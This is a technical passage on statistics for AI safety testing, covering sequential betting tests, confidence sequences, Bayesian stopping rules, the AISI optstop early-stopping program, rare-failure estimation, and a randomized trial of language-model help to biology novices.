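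A tester who is unsure which failure rate to bet on can split the money. With half on zero and half on 0.2%, a clean run of 326 trials is enough. If the model fails once, the half on zero is lost, and the other half needs 659 clean trials in total, compared with 573 if the tester had put everything on 0.2%.

### Why the tester may stop at any time

Jean Ville showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Suppose many bettors each start with one unit and leave as soon as they have 20. If the game is fair or unfavourable, no plan for when to leave can raise their average final money above one unit. The average would be above one if more than 5% left with 20, so at most 5% ever reach 20, however long they play.

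Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, prove that a method keeps the chance of ever making a false claim at or below 5% if and only if it keeps the chance of a false claim at or below 5% at whatever moment the tester stops. That includes unplanned stops, such as when the budget runs out or the release date arrives. The paper also proves that every method with this guarantee either uses a process like the bettor's money, explicitly or implicitly, or can be matched or improved on by one that does. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 checks, an e-value gave false results in 2.2% of studies.

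The tester must place each bet before seeing the outcome. The tester may change the bet between trials, but may not drop a failure from the record or abandon a losing run and start again with one fresh unit. A developer who tests several versions of a safety filter and releases the best one has a similar problem. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, warn that the setting with the lowest observed risk may rank first by luck, and they control the error across all the settings. The simplest way to do this for ten settings is to require winnings of 200 from each instead of 20. A bet on zero then needs 528 clean trials per setting, less than twice as many as before.

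A confidence sequence extends the idea from one limit to a range of rates. The tester runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate and, after each trial, keeps the rates whose bets have never reached 20. With 95% probability, the true rate stays in the range throughout testing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate with that probability only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

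The range is wider in return. Ramdas and colleagues give a formula for the average of measurements with a standard deviation of 1. After $t$ measurements, the range extends on each side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+1/t)\,\ln\!\left((t+1)/\alpha^2\right)}{t}}.$$

After 100 measurements this is 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary interval. The tester would need about 306 measurements to reach 0.20.

For clean runs, the correction need not loosen the bound. If the tester bets on a rate of zero against every candidate, the upper end after $n$ clean trials is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, the same as the ordinary bound from the previous section. The tester can check this bound after every trial, provided they accept that after one failure there is no bound at all. The developer in the first example went wrong by using the clean-run bound until a failure occurred and then switching to another.

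### Whether Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule

Many Bayesians hold that the reason for stopping is irrelevant once the results are in. Suppose two testers each record one failure in 472 trials. One had planned 472 trials, and the other stopped because the result had just become good enough. For any failure rate $p$, the probability of the sequence of outcomes is $p(1-p)^{471}$ for both testers, since the second tester's decision to stop depended only on outcomes already in the record. Bayes' rule combines only this probability with the prior, so testers with the same prior reach the same credible interval. This view is attractive in practice because an outsider can inspect the outcomes but not what the testers would have done if the results had been different.

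Critics ask how often such a procedure passes a bad model. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, and testing stops as soon as the probability of a rate below 1% reaches 95%, a model passes after 298 trials with no failures, 472 with one, 627 with two, or 772 with three. Each is one trial fewer than the developer in the first example needed, so a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% still passes about 11% of the time by the fourth of these stopping points.

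The Bayesian 95% is an average over all the failure rates in the prior, not a claim about models at exactly 1%. If the failure rates of all models tested really were spread as the prior describes, at least 95% of the models that passed would have rates below 1%, whatever the stopping rule. But we can infer little from this average about a developer whose models all have rates close to the limit.

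According to Patra and Jha, the belief that Bayesian tests are immune to stopping rules is folklore. They credit two 2021 papers, one by de Heide and Grünwald and one by Hendriksen and colleagues, with showing that it holds only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. These tests use a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over the prior when a hypothesis covers many rates.

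If each hypothesis is a single rate, no averaging is needed, and the Bayes factor for 0.2% against 1% equals the winnings from the bet on 0.2%. Ville's inequality applies, and the two sides agree on the error rate. If the hypotheses are ranges, the guarantee can fail. Suppose an evaluator gives even odds to "below 1%" and "1% or more", and treats all rates within each range as equally likely. After only 18 clean trials, the Bayes factor is 20.8 and the probability of a rate below 1% is 95%. Yet a model with a rate of exactly 1% completes 18 clean trials 83% of the time. The prior for the unsafe range puts almost all its weight on rates such as 30% or 60%, which a few clean trials rule out. This prior would mislead the evaluator even if they planned to check the results only once.

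For release decisions, the critics seem to have the better case. The developer usually chooses when to stop and benefits if the model passes, so a regulator has good reason to ask how often the procedure would pass a model just over the limit. A Bayesian developer can answer by simulating its stopping rule on such models. According to Patra and Jha, draft international guidance on adaptive clinical trials already calls for users of Bayesian designs to document their priors and how often the design leads to wrong conclusions in simulations.

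### Audits in which the tester chooses each case

Zhou and colleagues apply e-values to auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results, often with only 10 to 50 cases. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of use and on which the system's average score is below a target. In each round, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it, scores the answer and updates the bets.

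One bet is against the hypothesis that the system has no failure mode. Suppose the target is 85% correct answers and the auditor bets that the chosen groups get only 70%. Each wrong answer doubles the money and each right answer loses 18% of it, so five wrong answers in a row bring the total past 20. The auditor can change groups freely, because if the hypothesis is true, every large enough group meets the target and no choice of groups gives a favourable bet. Kaur counted a whole campaign as one trial, but Zhou and colleagues can count each case separately, because an e-value requires only that each bet be fair or unfavourable given everything that came before.

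To pass a system, the auditor uses a second bet, against their own claim that the strategy will have settled on failing groups by case $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before case $m$, since the auditor might still find the failure mode just before then. The second bet therefore starts at case $m$, which was 40 in their main experiment. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so each bet can use the threshold of 20 without a correction for testing twice.

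That experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated systems that were weak in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. An automated auditor that had to learn this from the results needed more cases, but found the weakness more often than sampling plans fixed in advance did. Another audit covered a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category, and the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

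A pass is harder to interpret. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failure mode, because their strategies would never have found it. Those passes were statistically correct, since the rejected claim was about the strategy rather than the system. A pass shows that the system has no failure mode only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that existed, and Zhou and colleagues prove this only in the limit of an unlimited budget.

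These small numbers of cases will also not be enough for most safety limits. If the target is 99% safe answers and the auditor bets that the chosen groups never fail, the second bet is the same as the bet on zero in the table, and a pass takes 299 clean cases from case $m$ onwards. The experiments looked for groups that made up at least 5% of use, and requests for help with a biological weapon are far rarer than that. The auditor must also draw cases at random from a group, which a red-teamer who writes one ingenious prompt does not do. Zhou and colleagues accept that when auditors generate their own cases, the finding applies to the mixture they generated. The method has not yet been tried with human auditors.

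### One pooled test or one for each category

Many safety tests cover several categories, such as types of harm or languages. Hait compares two ways to run a sequential test on them when the goal is to show that one system is better than another. In the pooled design, the evaluator chooses a weight for each category, samples categories in those proportions, and keeps a single confidence sequence for the overall difference. In the stratified design, the evaluator keeps a confidence sequence for each category and adds them up with the same weights. These sequences have to share the 5% allowance for error, and their widths add up, so with $J$ similar categories the combined range is at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide as the pooled one, and the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to $J$.

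Hait simulated a comparison of two systems across four categories, with an average difference of 7.3 percentage points. The pooled design took a median of 965 paired trials to identify the better system, or 765 when the evaluator sampled the noisier categories more often and reweighted the results. The best stratified design took 4,520. The evaluator checked the pooled results every 10 pairs and the stratified ones every 40, but this explains little of the gap, since checking the pooled results every 100 pairs raised the medians only to 1,005 and 805. A fixed test with one planned check and known variances would need about 403 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hait cautions that the two kinds of test offer different guarantees, but the figures give an idea of how many extra pairs an evaluator needs to be free to stop at any time.

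The stratified design needs many more pairs when there are more categories. Hait replayed published results for two language models on 57 academic subjects, where the better model led by about ten percentage points. The median number of pairs needed ranged from about 24,000 to 33,000 across the stratified designs. Adapting the number of trials in each subject to the results reduced the total by 6% to 28% compared with running the same number in every subject.

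The pooled design is valid for one set of weights, chosen beforehand, which can be a serious limitation for safety. If a model never fails in nine equally weighted categories and fails 5% of the time in the tenth, its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and a pooled test with a limit of 1% should eventually pass it. A developer who wants to make a claim about each category needs a separate sequence of trials for each. Hait points out that a developer who only needs to show that the overall result holds under several plausible sets of weights can test each set at the full 5% level and require all of them to pass. If the claim is false for any set, a false verdict would require an error in that set's test, which has at most a 5% chance.

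### Using the records of earlier models

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to use fewer trials by predicting the results. They estimate a new model's accuracy, with a confidence sequence, on a fixed set of questions that earlier models have already answered. They use the earlier models' results to predict the new model's chance of getting each question right, then choose informative questions to ask next and update the predictions after each answer. They stop testing when the confidence sequence is narrow enough.

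In their theory, poor predictions cannot make the confidence sequence invalid, because the evaluator makes each prediction before seeing the answer. They do make the range shrink more slowly. The range also shrinks more slowly if the evaluator almost never asks certain questions, because the evaluator then has to bet cautiously in case one of them has a surprising answer.

The savings were uneven. Hsu and Shekhar simulated five kinds of new model on 500 questions, and no method of choosing questions was best for all five. With a betting method, random choice was competitive throughout and sometimes beat more elaborate strategies. Predictions helped least when the new model differed most from its predecessors. That is a drawback for pre-deployment testing, because such differences are a large part of what testers are looking for.

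The paper is a preliminary version, and a developer could not yet cite its program's output as a guarantee. The program checks a grid of 200 or 400 candidate accuracies instead of all possible values, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut is not valid in general. In the simulations where they knew each question's true success rate, the program's coverage was still consistent with the intended 95%.

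## Stopping when the estimate is precise

Wald's test and its successors give a verdict about a limit that the tester chose beforehand. Evaluators often have no such limit and only want to know how often a model does something. They can stop when the interval around their estimate is narrower than a chosen width. This can save a lot of testing, because later trials add much less precision than early ones. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark covering 206 models, users who accept a margin of three percentage points either way need only about 15% of the samples. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of finding the narrowest interval possible on a fixed budget.

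The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a free program called optstop that makes these decisions during a test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works and how well it performed. The program is meant to reduce the cost of testing. A single task in some tests of AI agents costs hundreds of dollars in computing, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* adds that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

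### Pooling results across items

Testers usually run each item several times, and items differ a great deal. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, differences between items account for about 72% of the underlying variation in results, while the choice of language model accounts for about 6%. Evaluators ignore these differences if they treat all trials as alike, but they have only a few repeats to work with if they analyse each item separately.

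As a compromise, a hierarchical model treats the items' failure rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the data. This pulls each item's estimate towards the group average, most strongly when the item has few repeats. Suppose the other items suggest an average failure rate of 5%, with as much weight as ten trials. An item with two failures in two repeats then gets an estimate of 21% instead of 100%, and an item with no failures in two repeats gets 4% instead of 0%. This method, called partial pooling, makes the group's average more stable, but it also makes an extreme item look more ordinary, so a tester who is looking for one dangerous prompt should also examine the raw results.

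*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the AISI package for analysing finished evaluations in this way. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. The plain average over all items is 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 66%, halfway between the two subjects. Luettgau and colleagues consider the plain average an overestimate, but it measures performance on a typical item, while the model's estimate measures performance on a typical subject. An evaluator has to decide which of these matters before using either figure to support a finding.

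The case for pooling is strongest when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of calculating uncertainty on a benchmark for agents and found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from resampling whole groups of results.

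### One cycle of optstop

Suppose testers have 200 harmful requests and plan to run each one ten times, for a total of 2,000 trials. They score a harmful answer as 1 and a safe answer as 0. They shuffle the requests, because a list sorted by difficulty would distort the early estimates. The test runs in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. As AISI's *Early Stopping* explains, Inspect calls the stopping program before each trial, and the program can cancel that trial. The log lists every cancelled trial, so an outsider can check the decisions.

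After each trial, optstop updates its estimate for that item. If the item has produced $s$ harmful answers in $n$ repeats, the estimate is a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha_0 + s$ and $\beta_0 + n - s$. The prior values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are small, and their influence fades as repeats accumulate. The item needs no more repeats once its 97% credible interval is narrower than the threshold, here 0.05, or five percentage points. With pass/fail scores, ten repeats are too few to reach that threshold. Even ten identical outcomes leave an interval about 0.25 wide, and it takes nearly 60 to get below 0.05. A design like this one can therefore save trials only by stopping the whole group.

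After each batch of trials (every ten, in some of Pilditch's analyses), optstop fits a hierarchical model to all the items in the group:

$$\ln\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} = \mu + \sigma z_i, \qquad s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the rate for item $i$, $\mu$ is the centre of the group on the log-odds scale, $\sigma$ measures how much the items differ, and $z_i$ is a standard normal variable that places each item within the group. The default prior for $\mu$ is centred on a rate of 50%. The program draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the data, and averages the $\theta_i$ in each set. The narrowest range that contains 97% of these averages is the group's credible interval. If this interval is narrower than 0.05, optstop cancels the group's remaining trials. Otherwise the testers collect another batch and the cycle repeats.

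How long this takes depends on the rate. For $n$ independent trials with rate $p$, the width of a 97% interval is roughly

$$W \approx 4.34\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

so a width of 0.05 requires about 1,880 trials at a rate of 50% but only about 360 at 5%. The threshold matters too. In a test with three benchmarks and 1,500 planned trials, optstop used 608 trials with a threshold of 0.05 and 117 with a threshold of 0.2.

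The width rule does not depend on where a safety limit lies. Luettgau and colleagues describe a developer that becomes concerned when a model gets 25% of a benchmark right, and point out that 24.9% and 25.1% should cause about equal concern. With a 25% limit, a group following the width rule could stop at an interval from 23% to 27% without knowing whether the model exceeds the limit, or could continue for hundreds of trials after it was clear that a model scoring around 60% did.

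### When the interval has almost stopped shrinking

Some groups would need an impractical number of trials to reach the threshold, so optstop has a fallback rule. It records the interval's width after each update and fits a straight line to the most recent widths (15 by default). Once it has at least four slope estimates, it stops running trials for that group if the slope is close enough to zero and is not becoming steeper. A group that meets neither rule completes its planned trials.

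With independent trials, the interval's width keeps shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so AISI overstates the point when it describes this as stopping when the interval no longer changes and there is nothing more to learn from the data. The slope becomes small because $n$ is large, so choosing a cut-off for the slope amounts to choosing a sample size.

The fallback rule's default cut-off is a change of 0.00001 per update. With independent trials, a rate of 50% and an update every ten trials, the slope becomes that small only after more than 10,000 trials. The interval would have narrowed past the 0.05 threshold long before then. Pilditch reports that none of the nine validation settings would have triggered the rule at its defaults. To test it, he loosened the cut-off a hundredfold and used simulated data. The rule then saved 75% to 81% of trials whether the target width was 0.05, 0.01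 or 0.005. Under the same assumptions, the looser cut-off stops testing after about 490 trials, when the interval is still about 0.10 wide. A report should therefore identify the rule that ended the test, because a group that stopped on a plateau may have a much wider interval than the tester asked for.

### Nine tests run to the end

Pilditch checked optstop by running every planned trial and comparing the full result with the result at the point where optstop would have stopped. This measures directly whether further trials of the same kind would have changed the finding. The check covered nine settings, made up of three types of scoring at low, middle and high levels of performance, with about 2,000 planned trials in each. The rubric and continuous settings all used WritingBench, a test of writing quality, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 limited to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens.

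| Setting | Trials before stopping | Full result minus early result, 94% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, low (MATH, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 318 | −0.010 to +0.025 | Undecided |
| Pass/fail, middle (GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o) | 815 | −0.029 to +0.007 | Undecided |
| Pass/fail, high (MMLU, GPT-4o) | about 460 | −0.003 to +0.012 | Yes |
| Rubric of 0 to 10, low | about 490 | −0.016 to +0.017 | Yes |
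| Rubric of 0 to 10, middle | 857 | −0.018 to +0.029 | Yes |
| Rubric of 0 to 10, high | 152 | −0.114 to −0.001 | Undecided |
| Continuous, low | 54 | −0.002 to +0.005 | Yes |
| Continuous, middle | 142 | −0.004 to +0.005 | Yes |
| Continuous, high | 100 | −0.002 to +0.009 | Yes |

optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Pilditch counted two results as equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 0.02 of zero, or within 0.10 on the ten-point rubric. Six settings passed. In the two undecided pass/fail settings the differences were small, but pass/fail scores carry so little information that the intervals were too wide to settle the question. Both would have passed with a tolerance of 0.05. In the undecided rubric setting, optstop stops according to the most common score, while the comparison used the average score, and the two can differ.

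Pilditch then pooled all nine settings in a second hierarchical model. The average effect of stopping early was +0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003. He says that this resolves the three undecided cases. But most safety tests are pass/fail, and the pooled average mostly reflects other kinds of scoring. Going by the reported uncertainties, the three pass/fail settings contribute only about a twentieth of its weight. The evidence for pass/fail tests is therefore the three individual results, which suggest that stopping early probably changed the score by no more than two or three percentage points. That limit is reassuring for a model that scores 50%, but far too coarse for a failure rate of 0.5%.

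A fixed sample of the same size would have done about as well as optstop. Pilditch took plain averages at optstop's stopping points, over 100 random orderings of the items. These came within 0.017 of the full result for pass/fail scores and within 0.003 for continuous ones. The program's advantage is that nobody has to guess the right sample size in advance. Designs with fewer items or repeats will save less. A conference abstract of *Knowing When to Stop* called the design of 200 items and ten repeats "representative", but the full paper calls it only "illustrative".

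### How often a narrow interval contains the true rate

Agreement with the full run shows that the finding is stable, but the interval might still not contain the true rate, for two reasons.

Stopping as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough can make the estimate less reliable than its stated confidence level. The interval's width depends on the observed rate, and it shrinks fastest when early results are nearly all passes or nearly all failures, so a tester who stops at the first narrow interval will stop too often on a chance streak. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) calls it a fundamental mistake to assume that an ordinary interval keeps its stated confidence level under this rule. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) calculated the exact coverage of several such rules, with a margin of five percentage points and 90%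 confidence. For all but one of the truly sequential methods, coverage fell below 90% at some true rates.

However, *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) shows that stopping at a target width is asymptotically valid, meaning the error disappears as the target width shrinks and the sample grows. Testers can also use rules designed to give good coverage from the start, as in *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (2017). The problem is probably minor for a rate of 40% after 800 trials, but it is more serious for rare failures, where a long run may contain only one or two.

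Pilditch defends stopping once the estimate is precise by citing the Bayesian view that the reason for stopping does not affect the posterior. He concedes that this view does not strictly cover the item-level estimates, because their prior depends on the data. He also warns that optstop guarantees the width of an interval but not its coverage.

The other reason applies even when testers don't stop early. Pilditch simulated tests with 20, 50 or 100 items, ten repeats of each item, and a known average rate. The 94% intervals contained that average only about 80% of the time. He attributes the shortfall to small samples and to the model's indirect way of estimating the average. A short calculation suggests, more specifically, that the intervals are too narrow because the model averages the rates of only the items in the test. Its interval therefore reflects the noise in their repeats but not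 the variation due to which items the testers happened to draw. In his simulation these two sources of error were equally large, so an interval that covers only one of them is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and a 94% interval would contain the true average only 82% of the time.

This would also explain the perfect score in another check. Pilditch replayed the pass/fail and continuous data in 15 random orders for each setting, and all 90 early intervals contained the full-run result. The full run used the same items, so the check could not reveal error from the choice of items. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) warns that perfect scores like this usually mean a method has collected more data than it needed or produced intervals that are too wide. It seems fair to trust optstop's interval as a prediction of results from the remaining repeats of these items, but to widen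 it before making a claim about other prompts of the same kind.

The intervals may be too narrow even for the tested items. The model in optstop assumes that repeats of an item vary only as much as tosses of the same biased coin. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially with agents. AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the earlier package, reports that a statistical model with extra variation fitted the results better on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The tested AI models solved some GAIA tasks every time and others never.

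### Rates near zero

Serious failures are usually rare, and it takes fewer trials to narrow an interval to a fixed width when the failure rate is close to zero. If all failure rates are considered equally likely before testing, 68 trials without a failure are enough to narrow a 97% credible interval to a width below 0.05. A model that fails in 1% of trials has about a 50% chance of completing 68 trials without a failure.

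optstop has a safeguard for this. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the threshold. The real interval then has to be narrower than 0.01. The slope cut-off in the fallback rule also becomes five times stricter.

Pilditch tested the safeguard on simulated pass/fail data, with 200 items, ten repeats and an intended rate of 1%. The actual rate in the full set was 0.65%, or 13 trials in 2,000. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the actual rate, presumably because the prior centred on 50% still strongly influenced the estimate. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. With factors of 10 and 50, it ran between 1,590 and 1,920 trials, and the estimate was only slightly more accurate.

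In this experiment, however, the safeguard switched on at any estimated rate below 10%, while the default trigger is 1%. The run without the safeguard stopped at an estimate of 2.7%. If the program compares that estimate with the default trigger, the safeguard would have stayed off and testing would still have ended after 120 trials. The nine full tests don't show whether this would happen, because their lowest rate was about 5% and the safeguard never switched on. A tester who relies on the safeguard should first run a simulation with the default settings, or raise the trigger.

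The safeguard applies only to low scores, because Pilditch designed it to catch rare successes on difficult tasks and considers rare failures on easy tasks less important. A model that is rarely harmful therefore gets the extra trials if testers score a harmful answer as 1, since its score is near zero. If they score a safe answer as 1, its score is near 100% and optstop stops testing early.

### A failure rate of one in 10,000

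The pass/fail model in optstop cannot estimate average failure rates below 0.25%, or about one in 400. To keep the calculation stable, the program restricts each item's log-odds to between −6 and 6, which limits each item's rate, and therefore the group average, to between 0.25% and 99.75%. If an AI model fails once in 10,000 trials, its true rate is 25 times lower than that minimum. More trials without a failure would narrow the interval toward 0.25%, but it would never contain the true rate.

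Without the floor, an interval narrow enough for ordinary purposes would still reveal little about very low failure rates. With the simple interval, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, a clean run of 348 trials meets the stricter target width of 0.01, giving an interval from zero to just under 1%. This is good evidence that the model fails on less than 5% of requests of the tested kind. But, like a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts, it barely distinguishes a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

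A tester worried about a failure rate of one in 10,000 should choose a width on that scale. Narrowing the same interval to below 0.0001 takes about 35,000 trials without a failure. optstop's default threshold of 0.05 is 500 times as large.

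## Whether another batch would change the verdict and be worth its cost

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely another batch of trials is to reverse the verdict, and the width of an interval doesn't show that. Pilditch found this out for nine tests by running them to the end. A tester who has not run the remaining trials can calculate the chance of a reversal from the results so far.

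### The predictive probability of a flip

The predictive probability of a flip is the chance, given the data so far, that another batch of trials will change the verdict. Suppose testers start with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, and pass a model if the probability that its failure rate is below 5% exceeds 95%. They run 200 independent trials and see four failures. Their posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 197, which puts 97.4% of its probability below 5%, so the model passes. With five failures in the 200 trials, the figure would have been 93.9% and the model would have failed.

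Now suppose they consider running 200 more. Under the same rule, a model passes after 400 trials with up to 12 failures (a probability of 96.5%) and fails with 13 (94.0%). This model already has four, so nine or more failures in the new batch would reverse the pass. The testers don't know the true rate, so they average over the posterior. The chance of exactly $x$ failures in the new batch is

$$P(X=x)=\binom{200}{x}\,\frac{B(5+x,\;397-x)}{B(5,\;197)},$$

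where $B$ is the beta function. Adding up the terms from $x=9$ to $x=200$ gives 12.8%.

| Failures in the first 200 | Probability that the rate is below 5% | Verdict | Chance that 200 more trials reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.1% | Pass | 4.3% |
| 4 | 97.4% | Pass | 12.8% |
| 5 | 93.9% | Fail | 71.6% |
| 6 | 87.9% | Fail | 50.4% |
| 10 | 42.3% | Fail | 1.0% |

The jump between four failures and five happens because the rule requires strong evidence for a pass and none for a fail. Testers who see five failures still think the model is 94% likely to be acceptable, and a further batch will usually supply the evidence they lack. Developers therefore have a good reason to ask for more trials after a narrow fail and to avoid them after a narrow pass. If they extend the test only after a fail, a model with a failure rate of exactly 5% passes 5.2% of the time instead of 2.6%, unless the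 rule adjusts for the second look.

The calculation also depends on when the testers read the verdict. The next trial has a 2.5% chance of being a failure, which would immediately reverse the pass, but six clean trials after that would restore it. The chance that the verdict is a fail at some point during the batch is therefore higher than 12.8%.

The prior also affects the chance of a flip, even after 200 trials. A uniform prior has an average failure rate of 50%, which few testers would expect from a finished model. With a prior that averages 5% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19), the model is allowed 13 failures in 400 trials, and the chance of a flip falls to 6.2%. Testers who report a flip probability should say which prior they used.

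### Conditional power and the fragility index

Clinical researchers have asked similar questions for decades, because they often look at a trial's results before it ends. One of their tools is conditional power, which *Conditional power and friends* defines as the chance that the finished trial will show a statistically significant effect, given the results so far and an assumed effect size. In the example above, the counterpart is the chance of nine or more failures in the next 200 trials, which is 2.0% if the true failure rate is 2%, 15% if it is 3%, and 67% if it is 5%.

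Nobody knows the true rate, so the tester has to choose one to calculate the flip probability. Using the observed rate of 2% gives a flip probability about a sixth as large as the predictive one, because it ignores the possibility that the first batch was lucky. *Adaptive Design with Bayesian Informed Interim Decisions* describes the predictive version as an average of conditional power over the posterior. Its example is a simulated trial of mechanical support for the heart, in which the treatment helps little in the first year and much more afterwards. At the interim analysis, the predictive power was high enough to justify enlarging the trial, although the conditional power was not.

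Conditional power is still useful to a regulator who distrusts the developer's prior. If the true rate is 5%, the new batch would reverse the pass two times in three. The regulator can decide whether that is a good enough check without agreeing on how likely a 5% rate is.

The fragility index, by contrast, is calculated from trials already run. In *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials*, Matics, Khan and colleagues (2017) describe it as a measure of how many events a statistically significant result depends on. The median was seven in the 17 trials they analysed. The pass after four failures in 200 trials has an index of one, because changing a single outcome reverses it.

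*The weakness of fragility index exposed* reports a median positive fragility index of 5 in simulated trials with a range of planned sample sizes. Even moderately large, well-powered trials could score below 20. Researchers plan trials to be just large enough to detect the effect they expect, so a low index partly reflects good planning. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* objects that the index was introduced without adequate supporting simulations. Other critics have called it a p-value in disguise. *The Statistical Fragility of Operative vs Nonoperative Management for Achilles Tendon Rupture* responds to that criticism by recommending the index only as one additional aid to interpretation.

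A further problem for release decisions is that the index doesn't show whether more testing is likely to reverse a verdict. In the table, the verdicts after four and five failures both have an index of one, because changing one outcome would reverse either. But 200 more trials would reverse the first 13% of the time and the second 72% of the time. The index is still worth reporting, because it shows that a verdict is close to the threshold.

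### When another batch is worth its price

Even a good estimate of the flip probability doesn't settle whether to run the batch. That depends on what the developer would lose by acting on the wrong verdict. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* mentions choosing a sample size by utility as one of several Bayesian approaches, and the same reasoning applies here. Another batch is worth running if

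$$L_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{after}}] \;>\; C_{\text{trials}} + C_{\text{delay}},$$

where $L_{\text{now}}$ is the expected loss from the best decision on present evidence, $\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{after}}]$ is the average expected loss from the best decision after the batch, and the right-hand side is the batch's full price.

Suppose that holding back an acceptable model costs $1 million and releasing an unacceptable one costs $19 million. These costs fit the 95% rule because both decisions have an expected loss of $950,000 when the model has a 95% chance of being acceptable. After four failures in 200 trials, releasing the model has an expected loss of $486,000 (a 2.56% chance of losing $19 million) and holding it back has an expected loss of $974,000, so the developer would release it. If the developer first runs 200 more trials and then follows the rule, the expected loss falls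 by about $276,000, to about $210,000.

If a thousand developers were in this position, the second batch would reverse the verdict for about 128 of them. Only about 20 of those models would have failure rates of 5% or more, and the other 107 or so would be acceptable models held back by bad luck. About five in six reversals would therefore be mistakes, but the batch still has some value because one bad release does as much harm as 19 needless delays.

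If each trial costs $500, the batch costs $100,000. At another $50,000 for each day of delay, the batch is worth running if it takes three days but not if it takes four. When a test consists of single prompts, the trials may cost almost nothing, so the decision will depend almost entirely on the delay.

Another batch may not be worth running even if it is likely to change the verdict. Suppose the verdict on the model with five failures only determines which of two safety filters the developer installs, and the filters cost the same and work equally well. Another batch has a 72% chance of changing the choice, but the developer loses the same amount with either filter, so the batch avoids no loss.

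Something similar happens whenever the true rate is close to the limit and the cost of a wrong decision rises gradually. Suppose each percentage point above 5% makes releasing the model $1 million worse than holding it, and each point below makes it $1 million better. After 499 failures in 10,000 trials, the developer should release the model, though only just. Another 10,000 trials would reverse that decision about half the time. But the rate is very probably within half a point of the limit, so wrongly releasing or holding the model would cost little, and the second batch would save only about $61,000 on average. At $500 per trial, it would cost $5 million.

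The choice of costs can matter more than the test results. If the costs in the first example rose gradually in this way, the second batch of 200 trials would be worth about $2,700, a hundredth of its value in that example. A developer who wants to avoid further testing and a regulator who wants to require it could each get the answer they want from the same data by choosing the costs, so they should agree on the costs before anyone sees the results.

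### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One trial can cost far more than $500 when it involves people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the models' safety classifiers. Each participant was scheduled for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, which comes to nearly 24,000 hours across all participants. One participant's eight weeks counts as one trial here.

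The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also pooled the results across tasks with a hierarchical model, and estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

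Before the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core sequence. The exact 95% interval for 4 completions in 77 reaches only 12.8%, so success on anything like the expected scale is very unlikely for these models, these novices and this length of time. A smaller benefit remains quite possible, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

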